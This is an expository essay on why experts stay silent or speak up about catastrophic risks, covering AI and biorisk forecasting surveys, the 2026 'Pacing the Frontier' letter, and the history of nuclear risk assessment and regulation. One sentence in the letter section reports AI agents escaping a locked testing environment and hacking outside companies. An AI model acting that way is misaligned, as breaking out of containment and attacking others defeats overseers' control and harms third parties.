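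Scientists may also withhold warnings as a precaution, rather than to protect their reputations. One interviewee explained that telling the world a terribly destructive technology is within easy reach encourages people to explore it. Other warnings are given privately. A microbiologist reported trying to warn the researchers behind a controversial project on horsepox, a relative of smallpox, about the reaction it would provoke. Counting only public warnings therefore underestimates how many experts are worried.

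Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through contacts and referrals, and four-fifths of them worked in the United States. The interviews show which motives exist among senior researchers, but not how common each is. People's explanations of their own conduct can also be wrong or flattering.

In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people involved in governing AI or biotechnology, including civil servants, campaigners and company staff. One former civil servant hoped to be able to tell a general about working on catastrophic risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Another interviewee said the term scared senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Milder wording lets people warn at less personal risk, but a listener may not realise how serious the warning is.

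An epidemiologist who advised governments said health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies because funders see emergencies as unpredictable. An international civil servant said staff of bodies such as the World Bank had no incentive to look for risks, and reacted instead to their mandates, the news and rival agencies. But the former civil servant thought lack of time mattered as much as incentives, and compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs. More staff might help lawmakers who have no time to read a warning, but not those who have nothing to gain from reading it.

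### Scientific reputation and unorthodox warnings

Scientists' disapproval of unorthodox views matters for catastrophic risks, Price argues, because wrongly dismissing a warning could be so costly.

Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, applies this reasoning to AI. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about threats to humanity's existence. Price objects that the editors could not have had the expertise to be so certain when leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell shared the concern. Criminal courts put the heavier burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price puts the heavier burden on anyone who wants to set a catastrophic risk aside, because being wrong about that would also be so bad.

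One objection to Price's principle is that nobody has objective probabilities for such risks. Price answers that this is common in risk management, and that people must still decide what to do. Another objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a large enough disaster. He replies that decision-makers must rely on the expertise of those giving the warning, and that experts have claimed probabilities for AI disasters that are far from tiny. This second reply is weaker, because critics of the warnings dispute those estimates.

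Price's main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its rocket seals, had warned their managers that the seals could fail catastrophically. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against launching. A NASA official said he was appalled by their recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The engineers had designed the seals and had data, which may be why they spoke so openly. The neglect thesis predicts that people often will not speak up, but these engineers did, and the disaster still happened because others did not listen.

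A defender of scientific custom could reply to Price that most unorthodox claims are wrong, and that a field that never penalised them would waste a lot of time. Warnings also do not always damage a reputation. Russell gave the BBC's prestigious Reith Lectures in 2021, although an established professor can survive a controversy that might end a doctoral student's career. Both sides could agree that believing a warning should require strong evidence and that checking it should require less. Suppose one warning in a hundred is correct, each costs $1 million to check, and acting on the correct one would prevent $1 billion in losses. Checking all hundred would cost $100 million, a tenth of the losses prevented, so colleagues could reasonably want each warning checked even if they thought it was probably wrong.

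### Whether experts underrate the risks

Experts who keep quiet may still hold accurate beliefs. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks they knew about.

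The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures. The researchers counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example, as a catastrophe. The average estimate for AI systems with dangerous capabilities was 21.5% over five years, or about 4.7% a year. The experts thought practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce the five-year figure to 12%. They put the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers or states at 16.6%, or 7% with such precautions.

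These experts do not ignore catastrophic risk, though they may overrate it. Saeri and colleagues caution that the estimates reflect beliefs and may be poorly calibrated, and that domain experts often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. A financial loss alone could also count as a catastrophe in the survey, so the estimates are not forecasts of mass death. The survey recruited people who work on AI's harms, so their answers are little evidence of whether the engineers who build the systems are too relaxed.

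No one can yet say how often AI will contribute to a pandemic, but some of the predictions behind estimates of that risk are easier to check. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an LLM could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems by early 2026.

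Most participants did not expect that to happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did it by April 2025. An expert who gave both median answers would have had to think the result at most 20% likely by early 2026, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole 0.3%. Once the result occurred, her answers would have required her to raise her estimate fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. The experts had underestimated how soon AI would meet one of the conditions that they thought would make an epidemic more likely.

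A later study found errors in the other direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Some of the novices had only the internet, and others also had LLMs from mid-2025.

| Percentage of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
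|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five people with the internet alone and four who also had LLMs, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. It also provides little evidence about the more capable models released since. But the forecasters had expected a large benefit, and the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although only 17 virologists took part. This counts against the idea that specialists always play down the dangers of their own subject. However, the virologists were estimating what untrained outsiders could do, and a high estimate did not imply that their own experiments were unsafe.

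Before learning the trial's results, the median forecaster in this second group gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. This matched the earlier survey's figure, even though o3 had since passed the test that the earlier group expected to raise the risk to 1.5%. The groups were made up of different people answering slightly different questions, so the forecasts aren't necessarily contradictory. The second group may have doubted that success in a written test makes an attack much more likely. After seeing the results, they lowered their median to 0.2%.

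### Who joins a field and who leaves

Opinion in a field also depends on who chooses to work there. Someone who fears engineered viruses has a reason to study how to prevent their release, while a colleague who thinks the danger is negligible has a reason to carry on making them. Suppose 1,000 people train as virologists, of whom 300 are worried about a catastrophe and 700 are not. They could then take up careers as follows:

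| Career | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk research | 100 | 7 | 93% |
| Virology | 50 | 600 | 8% |
| Other work | 150 | 93 | 62% |
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A survey of risk researchers would find that 93% are worried, and a survey of working virologists would find that 8% are, even though nobody has lied, changed their mind or kept quiet to get a promotion. Combining the two surveys would give about 20%, which is still too low because neither survey would reach the half of worried people who have left both fields.

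Similar self-selection may have affected Saeri and colleagues' survey of AI experts. Only 163 of the 826 people invited directly or through colleagues took part, and others volunteered through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

Selection can also lead a field to neglect risks without changing anyone's beliefs. If careful virologists publish more slowly and so fail to get permanent posts, the field will gradually fill with less careful ones. Protecting people who speak up would do little about this, because most of those left would see nothing to report. Bringing in reviewers from outside the field would help more.

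People who stay in virology learn how well containment works, and people who leave may not, which complicates the comparison. To separate these explanations, researchers could question the same people at the start of their training and again ten years later. If individuals' views stayed the same while the field's membership changed, selection would explain the difference. If those who stayed became less worried, they might have learned that the risk was lower than they had thought, or come to believe what suited their careers.

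### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The prediction that experts will stay silent had its most visible test so far in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its co-founders. A day later, the number had reached 1,224 and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

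These signatures are hard to reconcile with the belief that people who build a risky technology will not discuss its dangers in public. But signing was probably much less risky than giving the warnings in the model. In the passage that Reece (2026) quoted, the signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They did not predict a specific disaster by a specific date, so a year without one could not prove them wrong. They also did not ask their own companies to stop work and lose customers to rivals that continued.

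Recent events had made the danger easier to show. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that the industry might have to pace AI development. In the *Crying wolf* studies, people were more willing to warn when they had objective evidence and when others had spoken first, and many of the signatories had both.

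In 2024, The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had complained in a letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Six of them (46%) stayed anonymous. As a rough comparison, a later list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved under the title *Pacing the Frontier* has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones (24%).

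The lower share fits the claim that people find it easier to warn together. It could equally reflect the support of senior executives, because the 2024 signatories were criticising their employers and many of the 2026 signatories were agreeing with theirs. The order in which people signed would help distinguish these explanations. If hundreds of junior staff signed before any executive did, the first would be the better explanation. A harder test of the silence prediction would be a launch that executives wanted but their engineers thought too dangerous.

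## Estimating nuclear accidents that have never happened

Probabilistic risk assessment is a way to estimate how often nuclear meltdowns will happen without waiting for them to occur. Analysts break a disaster down into smaller failures that are common enough to count, such as a jammed valve or a pump that will not start, and then combine their probabilities. If the method works, officials can weigh a warning about a rare disaster before the disaster occurs, and the person giving the warning can support it with a calculation instead of a hunch. The American nuclear industry took more than twenty years to get from the idea to a full attempt.

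### Worst cases without probabilities

In the late 1940s, a committee led by the physicist Edward Teller used distance as a substitute for probability. It advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which later both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. The committee wanted nobody to live within a distance of a reactor, in miles, equal to 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) gives the example of a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, which needed five miles. A large modern power reactor, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat, would need 17. The committee argued that ignorance made such caution necessary, but the rule was unworkable even at remote Hanford, where the exclusion zones extended beyond the site.

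In 1953, the statistics director at General Electric's Hanford operation proposed estimating the risk of a disaster by examining each small malfunction in the chain that could lead to one and combining the results. Eight months later, the company concluded that it could not produce realistic figures. Its staff could not imagine every path to failure, and their failure records did not suit the calculation. The statisticians and reactor engineers also did not know each other's fields. The company lacked the capacity to make the estimate, even though it had not neglected the problem.

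The AEC had no probabilities for accidents, so it relied on engineers' judgement about which ones were credible. Designers had to show that a plant could cope with each credible accident, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, but could ignore events judged too unlikely, such as a meteorite strike.

The AEC's first major study of accidents at civilian reactors, WASH-740 (1957), estimated only the consequences. In its worst case, half the radioactive contents of a reactor core escaped and the wind carried them towards a city, killing 3,400 people, injuring 43,000 and doing $7 billion in damage. The analysts had no method for calculating how often this would happen, so nobody could work out the expected yearly toll. When the AEC updated the study in 1965 for larger reactors, the estimate rose to as many as 45,000 deaths, and officials withheld the result for years. They had a duty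 to promote nuclear power, and they had no credible probability to publish alongside the death toll.

By 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had new reasons to want an estimate of accident risk. Congress would soon decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what nuclear companies must pay after an accident, and the AEC had promised a study to inform its advice to Congress. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, AEC officials also wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Their adviser Stephen Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed calculating the risk using more powerful computers and better failure records. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes Hanauer as persuaded but troubled.

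About 60 people worked on the study, which took three years and cost about $4 million. Rasmussen was a paid consultant to the AEC, and his staff director was an AEC employee. The AEC was therefore paying for an estimate that it hoped would be low. This gave outsiders good reason to check the calculations, though it did not make the estimate wrong.

### An event tree and a fault tree

A reactor keeps producing heat after the nuclear reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are still radioactive. Water must keep flowing over the fuel to prevent it from melting. Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram to work out how the flow could fail. An event tree starts with a mishap and traces what could happen next, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. A fault tree starts with the failure of a system and works backwards to the smaller faults that could cause it.

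Suppose a simplified reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can supply enough water alone. Both draw from the same tank through the same valve. The valve jams 1 time in 100,000, and each pump fails 1 time in 1,000.

The fault tree for this cooling system has an "or" gate at the top, because cooling fails if the valve jams or both pumps fail. The pumps are joined by an "and" gate below it, because both must fail. The probabilities of independent faults multiply at an "and" gate, so both pumps fail 1 time in a million. Small probabilities roughly add at an "or" gate. The valve contributes 10 failures in a million and the pumps contribute 1, so cooling fails about 11 times in a million.

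The event trees use this result. Suppose the reactor loses its outside electricity supply once every ten years on average and then depends on emergency cooling. The chance of core damage by this route is 0.1 × 11 in a million, or 1.1 per million reactor-years. (A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.)

A small leak is rarer, say once in 1,000 reactor-years, but it can leave the reactor without cooling in two ways. The emergency cooling may fail immediately, which happens 0.011 times per million reactor-years. Or it may work until its water tank runs dry some hours later, when the operators have to switch the pumps to water that has collected on the floor of the building. If they get this wrong 1 time in 1,000, that adds 1 failure per million reactor-years.

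The three routes add up to a core damage frequency of 2.1 per million reactor-years, or about 1 in 470,000. An engineer can also see from each route's contribution where to spend money. A much more reliable valve would cut the total by almost half, and so would eliminating the operators' mistake.

### When one cause disables both pumps

These figures assume that the pumps fail independently. But real pumps may share a manufacturer, maintenance crew or electrical cables. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, the pumps fail together about 1 time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

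| Route to core damage | Pumps independent (per million reactor-years) | A tenth of pump failures shared (per million reactor-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside power lost, emergency cooling fails | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| Small leak, emergency cooling fails | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Small leak, operators fail to switch the water supply | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.1 | 12.2 |

The reactor is now nearly six times as dangerous, with core damage expected once in 82,000 years, although neither pump has become less reliable. Improving the valve is no longer the best repair, because it now accounts for only about 8% of the total risk. A third identical pump would barely help if the shared cause disabled it too. A pump with a different design and its own power source would help more.

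A shared cause also removes the chance to learn from smaller failures. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) illustrate this in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* with an accident that requires three independent faults, each with a 1 in 100 chance per opportunity. Over 10,000 opportunities, the accident would have about a 1% chance of happening, but staff would see each fault about 100 times. A single fire could cause all three faults without any such warning.

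On 22 March 1975, while Rasmussen's team was finishing its work, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama checked for air leaks with a candle and set fire to the insulation around the cables. The fire disabled systems that were meant to back one another up, partly because the builders had broken rules about keeping those systems' cables apart. After five and a half hours, the operators had lost control of all 11 valves needed to keep the pressure low. The only remaining source of water was a pump intended for another purpose, which was too small to be enough for long, but the operators repaired the valves in time.

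Rasmussen's team then estimated that such a fire had a 1 in 300 chance of causing a core melt. The last four valves had failed because they worked by compressed air and the air had run out, but the team treated their loss as a random event that could have come at any moment. Lewis and colleagues remark that, by the same mathematics, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next.

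### What WASH-1400 told the public

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975 and published the finished study that October. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its main estimates were:

| Accident | Yearly chance at one reactor | Yearly chance at 100 reactors |
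|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| At least 10 early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| At least 100 early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 1,000 early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The largest accident in the study would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards, and its probability was about 1 in a billion. Most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactive material. WASH-740 had left containment out of its worst case, so the results of the two studies are only partly comparable.

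According to the executive summary, 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people in a given year. An average person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident. In its press release, the NRC called the study "soundly based and impressive".

The summary's graphs of deaths left out cancers that would appear years later. Elsewhere, the summary estimated that an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over the next few decades. If that rate lasted 30 years, about 5,000 people would get cancer. An accident with that probability would probably cause fewer than ten early deaths, so anyone who looked only at the graph would have missed almost all the victims. The analysts explained that they could not make a like-for-like comparison because they lacked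 figures on long-term harm from other kinds of accident. They also noted that nobody could detect 170 extra cancers among the 17,000 that the exposed population would get each year anyway, which is a good reason to expect little public outcry but does not reduce the harm.

### The Lewis review

Critics soon attacked both the calculations and the summary, including in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. Morris Udall, who chaired the relevant committee in the House of Representatives, also expressed misgivings. The NRC then appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both critics and defenders of WASH-1400.

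Lewis and colleagues approved of the method and thought the NRC should use it more. But they could not tell whether the estimate of core melts was too high or too low, and they were certain that its margin of error was much too narrow. The analysts had little data on many failures, had used some poor statistics and had not convincingly accounted for failures with a shared cause. The reviewers were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little to the risk as the analysts claimed. Other choices tended to raise the estimate. The analysts had often chosen cautious values, and they had given operators no credit for improvising as they did at Browns Ferry.

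The estimates of harm were uncertain too. WASH-1400 assumed that hospitals across the country would give irradiated people careful supportive treatment. With only minimal treatment, about three times as many would die. For cancers caused by low doses, the reviewers thought the true figure might be five times the estimate, or at most ten times.

On the television program The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, in *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis explained that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. The industry was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, which defended earlier work by the Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the numbers were probably far too pessimistic and could be too optimistic by at most a factor of four.

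The reviewers criticised the executive summary most harshly because they considered it a poor description of the study. They also found the full report so hard to follow that outside experts could not check it properly. Some NRC staff had developed what the reviewers called a "siege mentality" and defended even a calculation that was plainly wrong. Constant and sometimes baseless attacks from opponents of nuclear power may have made it harder for the staff to recognise valid criticism.

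On 18 January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary of WASH-1400 and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. The commission kept the method but restricted its use, according to the policy statement and instructions that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could compare the importance of different accidents or designs, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities, and they could distribute the study only with the Lewis review attached.

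This is good evidence that an institution can correct an overconfident estimate of a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt. The correction took more than three years and required a sceptical congressman, independent experts and a commission willing to accept embarrassment. Inspections changed more slowly than the claims officials could make.

### Three Mile Island as a test of the method

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a fault during maintenance stopped the pumps supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then opened and stuck, letting cooling water escape as it would from a small broken pipe. A misleading indicator led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. They thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

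WASH-1400 had identified small leaks, ordinary shutdowns that go wrong and human error as important sources of risk, and this accident combined all three. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's researchers and regulators had both given too little weight to these smaller problems.

The reviewers wrote this before the accident, so their criticism did not depend on hindsight. It suggests neglect in the strict sense, since the NRC had published the evidence itself in 1975 and had the authority to act on it. Officials had some reason to distrust the study, which was under heavy criticism, but most of that criticism concerned the totals and gave little reason to doubt that a small leak was worth preparing for.

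The accident also exposed gaps in the method. Rasmussen's team had examined two reactors and applied the results to the whole industry, but neither had the same design as Three Mile Island. The team had mostly considered errors in which people failed to do something, whereas these operators deliberately turned down a working system. Event trees are also of little use for learning from near misses if reactor operators never hear about them. The same type of valve had stuck open at another plant in 1977, and no one had made sure that operators elsewhere understood the danger.

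The containment building held, and studies of the surrounding population found little or no effect on health. This matched the prediction that most core melts would kill nobody, although a single accident is weak evidence for it. The accident helped restore the method's reputation, and within a few years analysts were preparing assessments for individual plants.

### Safety goals and the accident record

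The NRC's 1986 policy statement, *Safety Goals for the Operations of Nuclear Power Plants*, set numerical goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. WASH-1400 put an American's yearly chance of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600, which would make the first goal 1 in 1.6 million a year.

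These goals guide regulators but have no legal force of their own. Because deaths are hard to estimate directly, NRC staff usually use two simpler benchmarks: core damage no more than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large, early release of radioactive material no more than once in 100,000. If all of the roughly 95 American reactors only just met the first benchmark, the country could expect core damage about once a century. A regulator would then have about a 28% chance of seeing at least one such accident during a 35-year career.

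Large American power reactors had operated for roughly 400 reactor-years when Three Mile Island's core melted. WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, which implies only a 2% chance of one by then. The study allowed for its probabilities being five times too low, which would raise the chance to 10%. The total is now about 5,000 reactor-years, with no second core melt at a large American plant. One melt in 5,000 reactor-years is four times the predicted rate, but the record is consistent, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate anywhere between 1 in 900 and 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year.

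Power reactors worldwide have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the accident rate calculated from this record depends on what counts as an accident. Chernobyl lost one reactor in 1986, and Fukushima lost three in 2011. Some critics also count partial melting in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 in Michigan in 1966 and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980.

| What people count | Events | Average rate per reactor-year |
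|---|---|---|
| Major accidents | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Reactors whose cores melted in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same reactors, plus the three earlier partial melts | 8 | 1 in 2,500 |

At 1 in 20,000, the expected number of core melts in all that time would be one. The chance of three or more separate accidents would be about 8%, which is low but would not rule out the estimate. The chance of five or more independent melts would be only 0.4%, which would all but rule it out. However, the same tsunami struck the three reactors that melted at Fukushima, so counting them as independent would be the mistake described in the two-pump example. Counting them as a single melt would also be a mistake when estimating harm, because three melted cores can release more radioactive material than one.

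Defenders of modern plants add that the Chernobyl reactor had a dangerous design that American utilities never used, and that every plant has changed since the earlier accidents. These are fair objections to applying a world average to a particular American reactor. But if analysts excluded every accident whose cause engineers had since fixed, the count would eventually fall to zero, regardless of the risk from causes nobody has found yet.

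Critics have objected to the predictions as well as the counting. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained that plants' own assessments covered only damage to the core and ignored the used fuel stored in pools. The group also complained that the NRC made owners calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the work. The NRC has since endorsed technical standards that make the assessments easier to check, but analysts still have to decide which accidents to include.

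### When the model itself may be wrong

A very low estimate can be less trustworthy than a moderately low one, even if the same people produce both with equal care. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain this with a short formula. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the claim that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

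The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. Suppose a model gives a risk of 1 in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The first term is then about 1 in a billion and the second is 1 in a million, so the total is about 1 in a million. That is a thousand times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong.

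If engineers cut the modelled risk to 1 in a trillion, the total risk would still be about 1 in a million, because almost all of it comes from the chance that the model is wrong. To lower the total, they would have to show that the model was less likely to be wrong, or that the public would be fairly safe even if it were. Ord and colleagues suggest relying on several independent arguments, which are less likely to all be flawed than a single argument is.

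The possibility that WASH-1400's analysts missed something important affects its lowest probabilities most. Suppose there was a 1% chance that they had, and that the true core melt rate in that case was 1 in 300, which American experience could not rule out in 1978. The combined estimate would be about 1 in 12,000, not very far from the original 1 in 20,000. For an accident with at least 1,000 early deaths, the original figure was 1 in 100 million. If the true rate in the flawed case was 1 in 100,000, the combined estimate would be 1 in 9 million, eleven times higher. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's colleagues, similarly doubted that analysts of such a complex system could be confident that the risk was far below what experience had shown. Fouchier's estimate of one laboratory pandemic in 33 billion years is much more sensitive to a possible mistake in the analysis than either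 reactor figure.

The chance that a model is flawed, and the risk if it is, are both guesses, so a sceptic could choose numbers that justify stopping the project. A flawed model may also err on the side of caution, as WASH-1400 did when it ignored operators' ability to improvise. The formula is therefore better for testing confidence in a very low risk estimate than for producing a new one.

Many engineers would reply that the exercise was more useful for finding specific weaknesses than for estimating total risk. Rasmussen's team found that a weakness in certain valves was the largest contributor to the risk of a core melt in one type of reactor. Plants with that weakness dealt with it without needing to know whether the overall risk was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000. The NRC applied the same reasoning in 1979, when it let staff use the method for comparisons even though it no longer stood by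 the total.

Comparisons can still mislead when analysts leave something out. In 2001, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio used a risk assessment to argue for postponing an inspection for cracks. The NRC accepted that the delay would add only about 1 in 200,000 to the yearly chance of core damage. When workers inspected the reactor in 2002, they found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. NRC analysts later put the chance of core damage over the year before the discovery at about 6 in 1,000, more than a thousand times the increase the agency had accepted in 2001.

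## Keeping a nuclear regulator independent of the industry

In 2001, the NRC let Davis-Besse's owner postpone an inspection, accepting a calculation from a company that stood to lose money by shutting down. Such agreement does not by itself show that an agency has come to serve the industry, though critics often see it as regulatory capture. The company may be right, or the agency may have no means of checking.

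### Capture, borrowed expertise and conflicting missions

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Daniel Carpenter, who led the research on drug approval deadlines, and the historian David Moss later proposed a stricter standard for showing that an industry has captured its regulator. A critic has to explain what the public interest required, show that the regulator repeatedly departed from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry worked for that result, for example by lobbying or by offering officials well-paid jobs when they leave government.

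A regulator that depends on the industry's expertise can make the same decisions as a captured one, even if the industry puts no pressure on it. If only the manufacturer has a good model of how a reactor core heats up, the inspector has to use the manufacturer's answer. Hiring engineers or paying an independent laboratory would help her, but it would do little for a captured agency, which could ignore their findings.

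A regulator has conflicting missions when lawmakers tell it both to promote a technology and to restrain it. An official may then approve a doubtful reactor because promotion is part of her job, without any pressure from the industry. The obvious remedy is to give the two jobs to different bodies. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, attribute capture in the nuclear sector to too little organisational, financial and legal separation between regulators and promoters. Separation makes capture harder, but companies can still try to influence a regulator that has no promotional duties.

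### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it. These duties soon conflicted over Fermi 1, a reactor planned for a site near Detroit. In June 1956, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, told the AEC there was too little evidence to be sure the reactor could operate there safely. The AEC withheld the committee's letter from the public and issued a construction permit two months later. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and making its reports on licence applications public. The case against the permit is based on what the AEC knew in 1956, not on the partial melting of Fermi 1's core in 1966.

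The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power because Congress had told it to. Industry capture is a poor explanation, because there was hardly an industry at the time. Many utilities were reluctant to build reactors, and the commission tried to persuade them with research and subsidies.

By the late 1960s, the AEC's regulators were also short of staff and expertise. Their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600% between 1965 and 1970, while the staff grew by about 50%. Another division of the AEC controlled the safety research they needed, and its director gave priority to developing a new type of reactor. When small-scale tests suggested that emergency cooling water might escape through a broken pipe before reaching the core, the AEC at first kept quiet about the results. Public hearings in 1972 revealed that some of the AEC's own experts doubted its emergency cooling rules.

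Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in October 1974. It gave licensing and inspection to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the job of promoting nuclear power to an energy research agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack* (Kaufman, 2025) attributes the NRC's creation to concern that the AEC had played too big a part in promoting the industry. The oil crisis was another reason for the change, because politicians wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy.

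Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) different instructions from those of its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but most of the NRC's staff came from the AEC and took time to change their habits. In 1979, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work.

### The tsunami estimates before Fukushima

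Japan did not separate regulating nuclear power from promoting it until after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Before the disaster, its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulatory and promotional posts.

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's northeast coast. Four of its six reactors stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, with most of their emergency generators and electrical switchboards in basements. TEPCO's estimates of the highest tsunami the plant might face changed greatly over the years:

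| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | The 1960 Chilean tsunami, as measured on that coast | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| March 2008 | An earthquake off Fukushima like one that struck farther north in 1896 | 15.7 m |
| Late 2008 | A model of the tsunami of the year 869 | About 9 m |
| 2009 | The engineers' method with newer data | 6.1 m |

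The 15.7-metre estimate stemmed from a July 2002 warning by a government earthquake research body, which put the chance of a large tsunami-producing earthquake somewhere along the trench off northeast Japan at about 20% over 30 years, or 6% for any particular stretch. The warning covered the sea off Fukushima, where no such earthquake was on record. In August, NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the effect on the plant. A TEPCO employee resisted for about 40 minutes, according to an email he wrote that emerged in later litigation, and NISA dropped the request.

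In 2006, TEPCO told a study group that included NISA staff that a tsunami one metre above ground level could cut off all power to one of the reactors. The company and the regulator therefore both knew what a flood could do, but not how likely one was.

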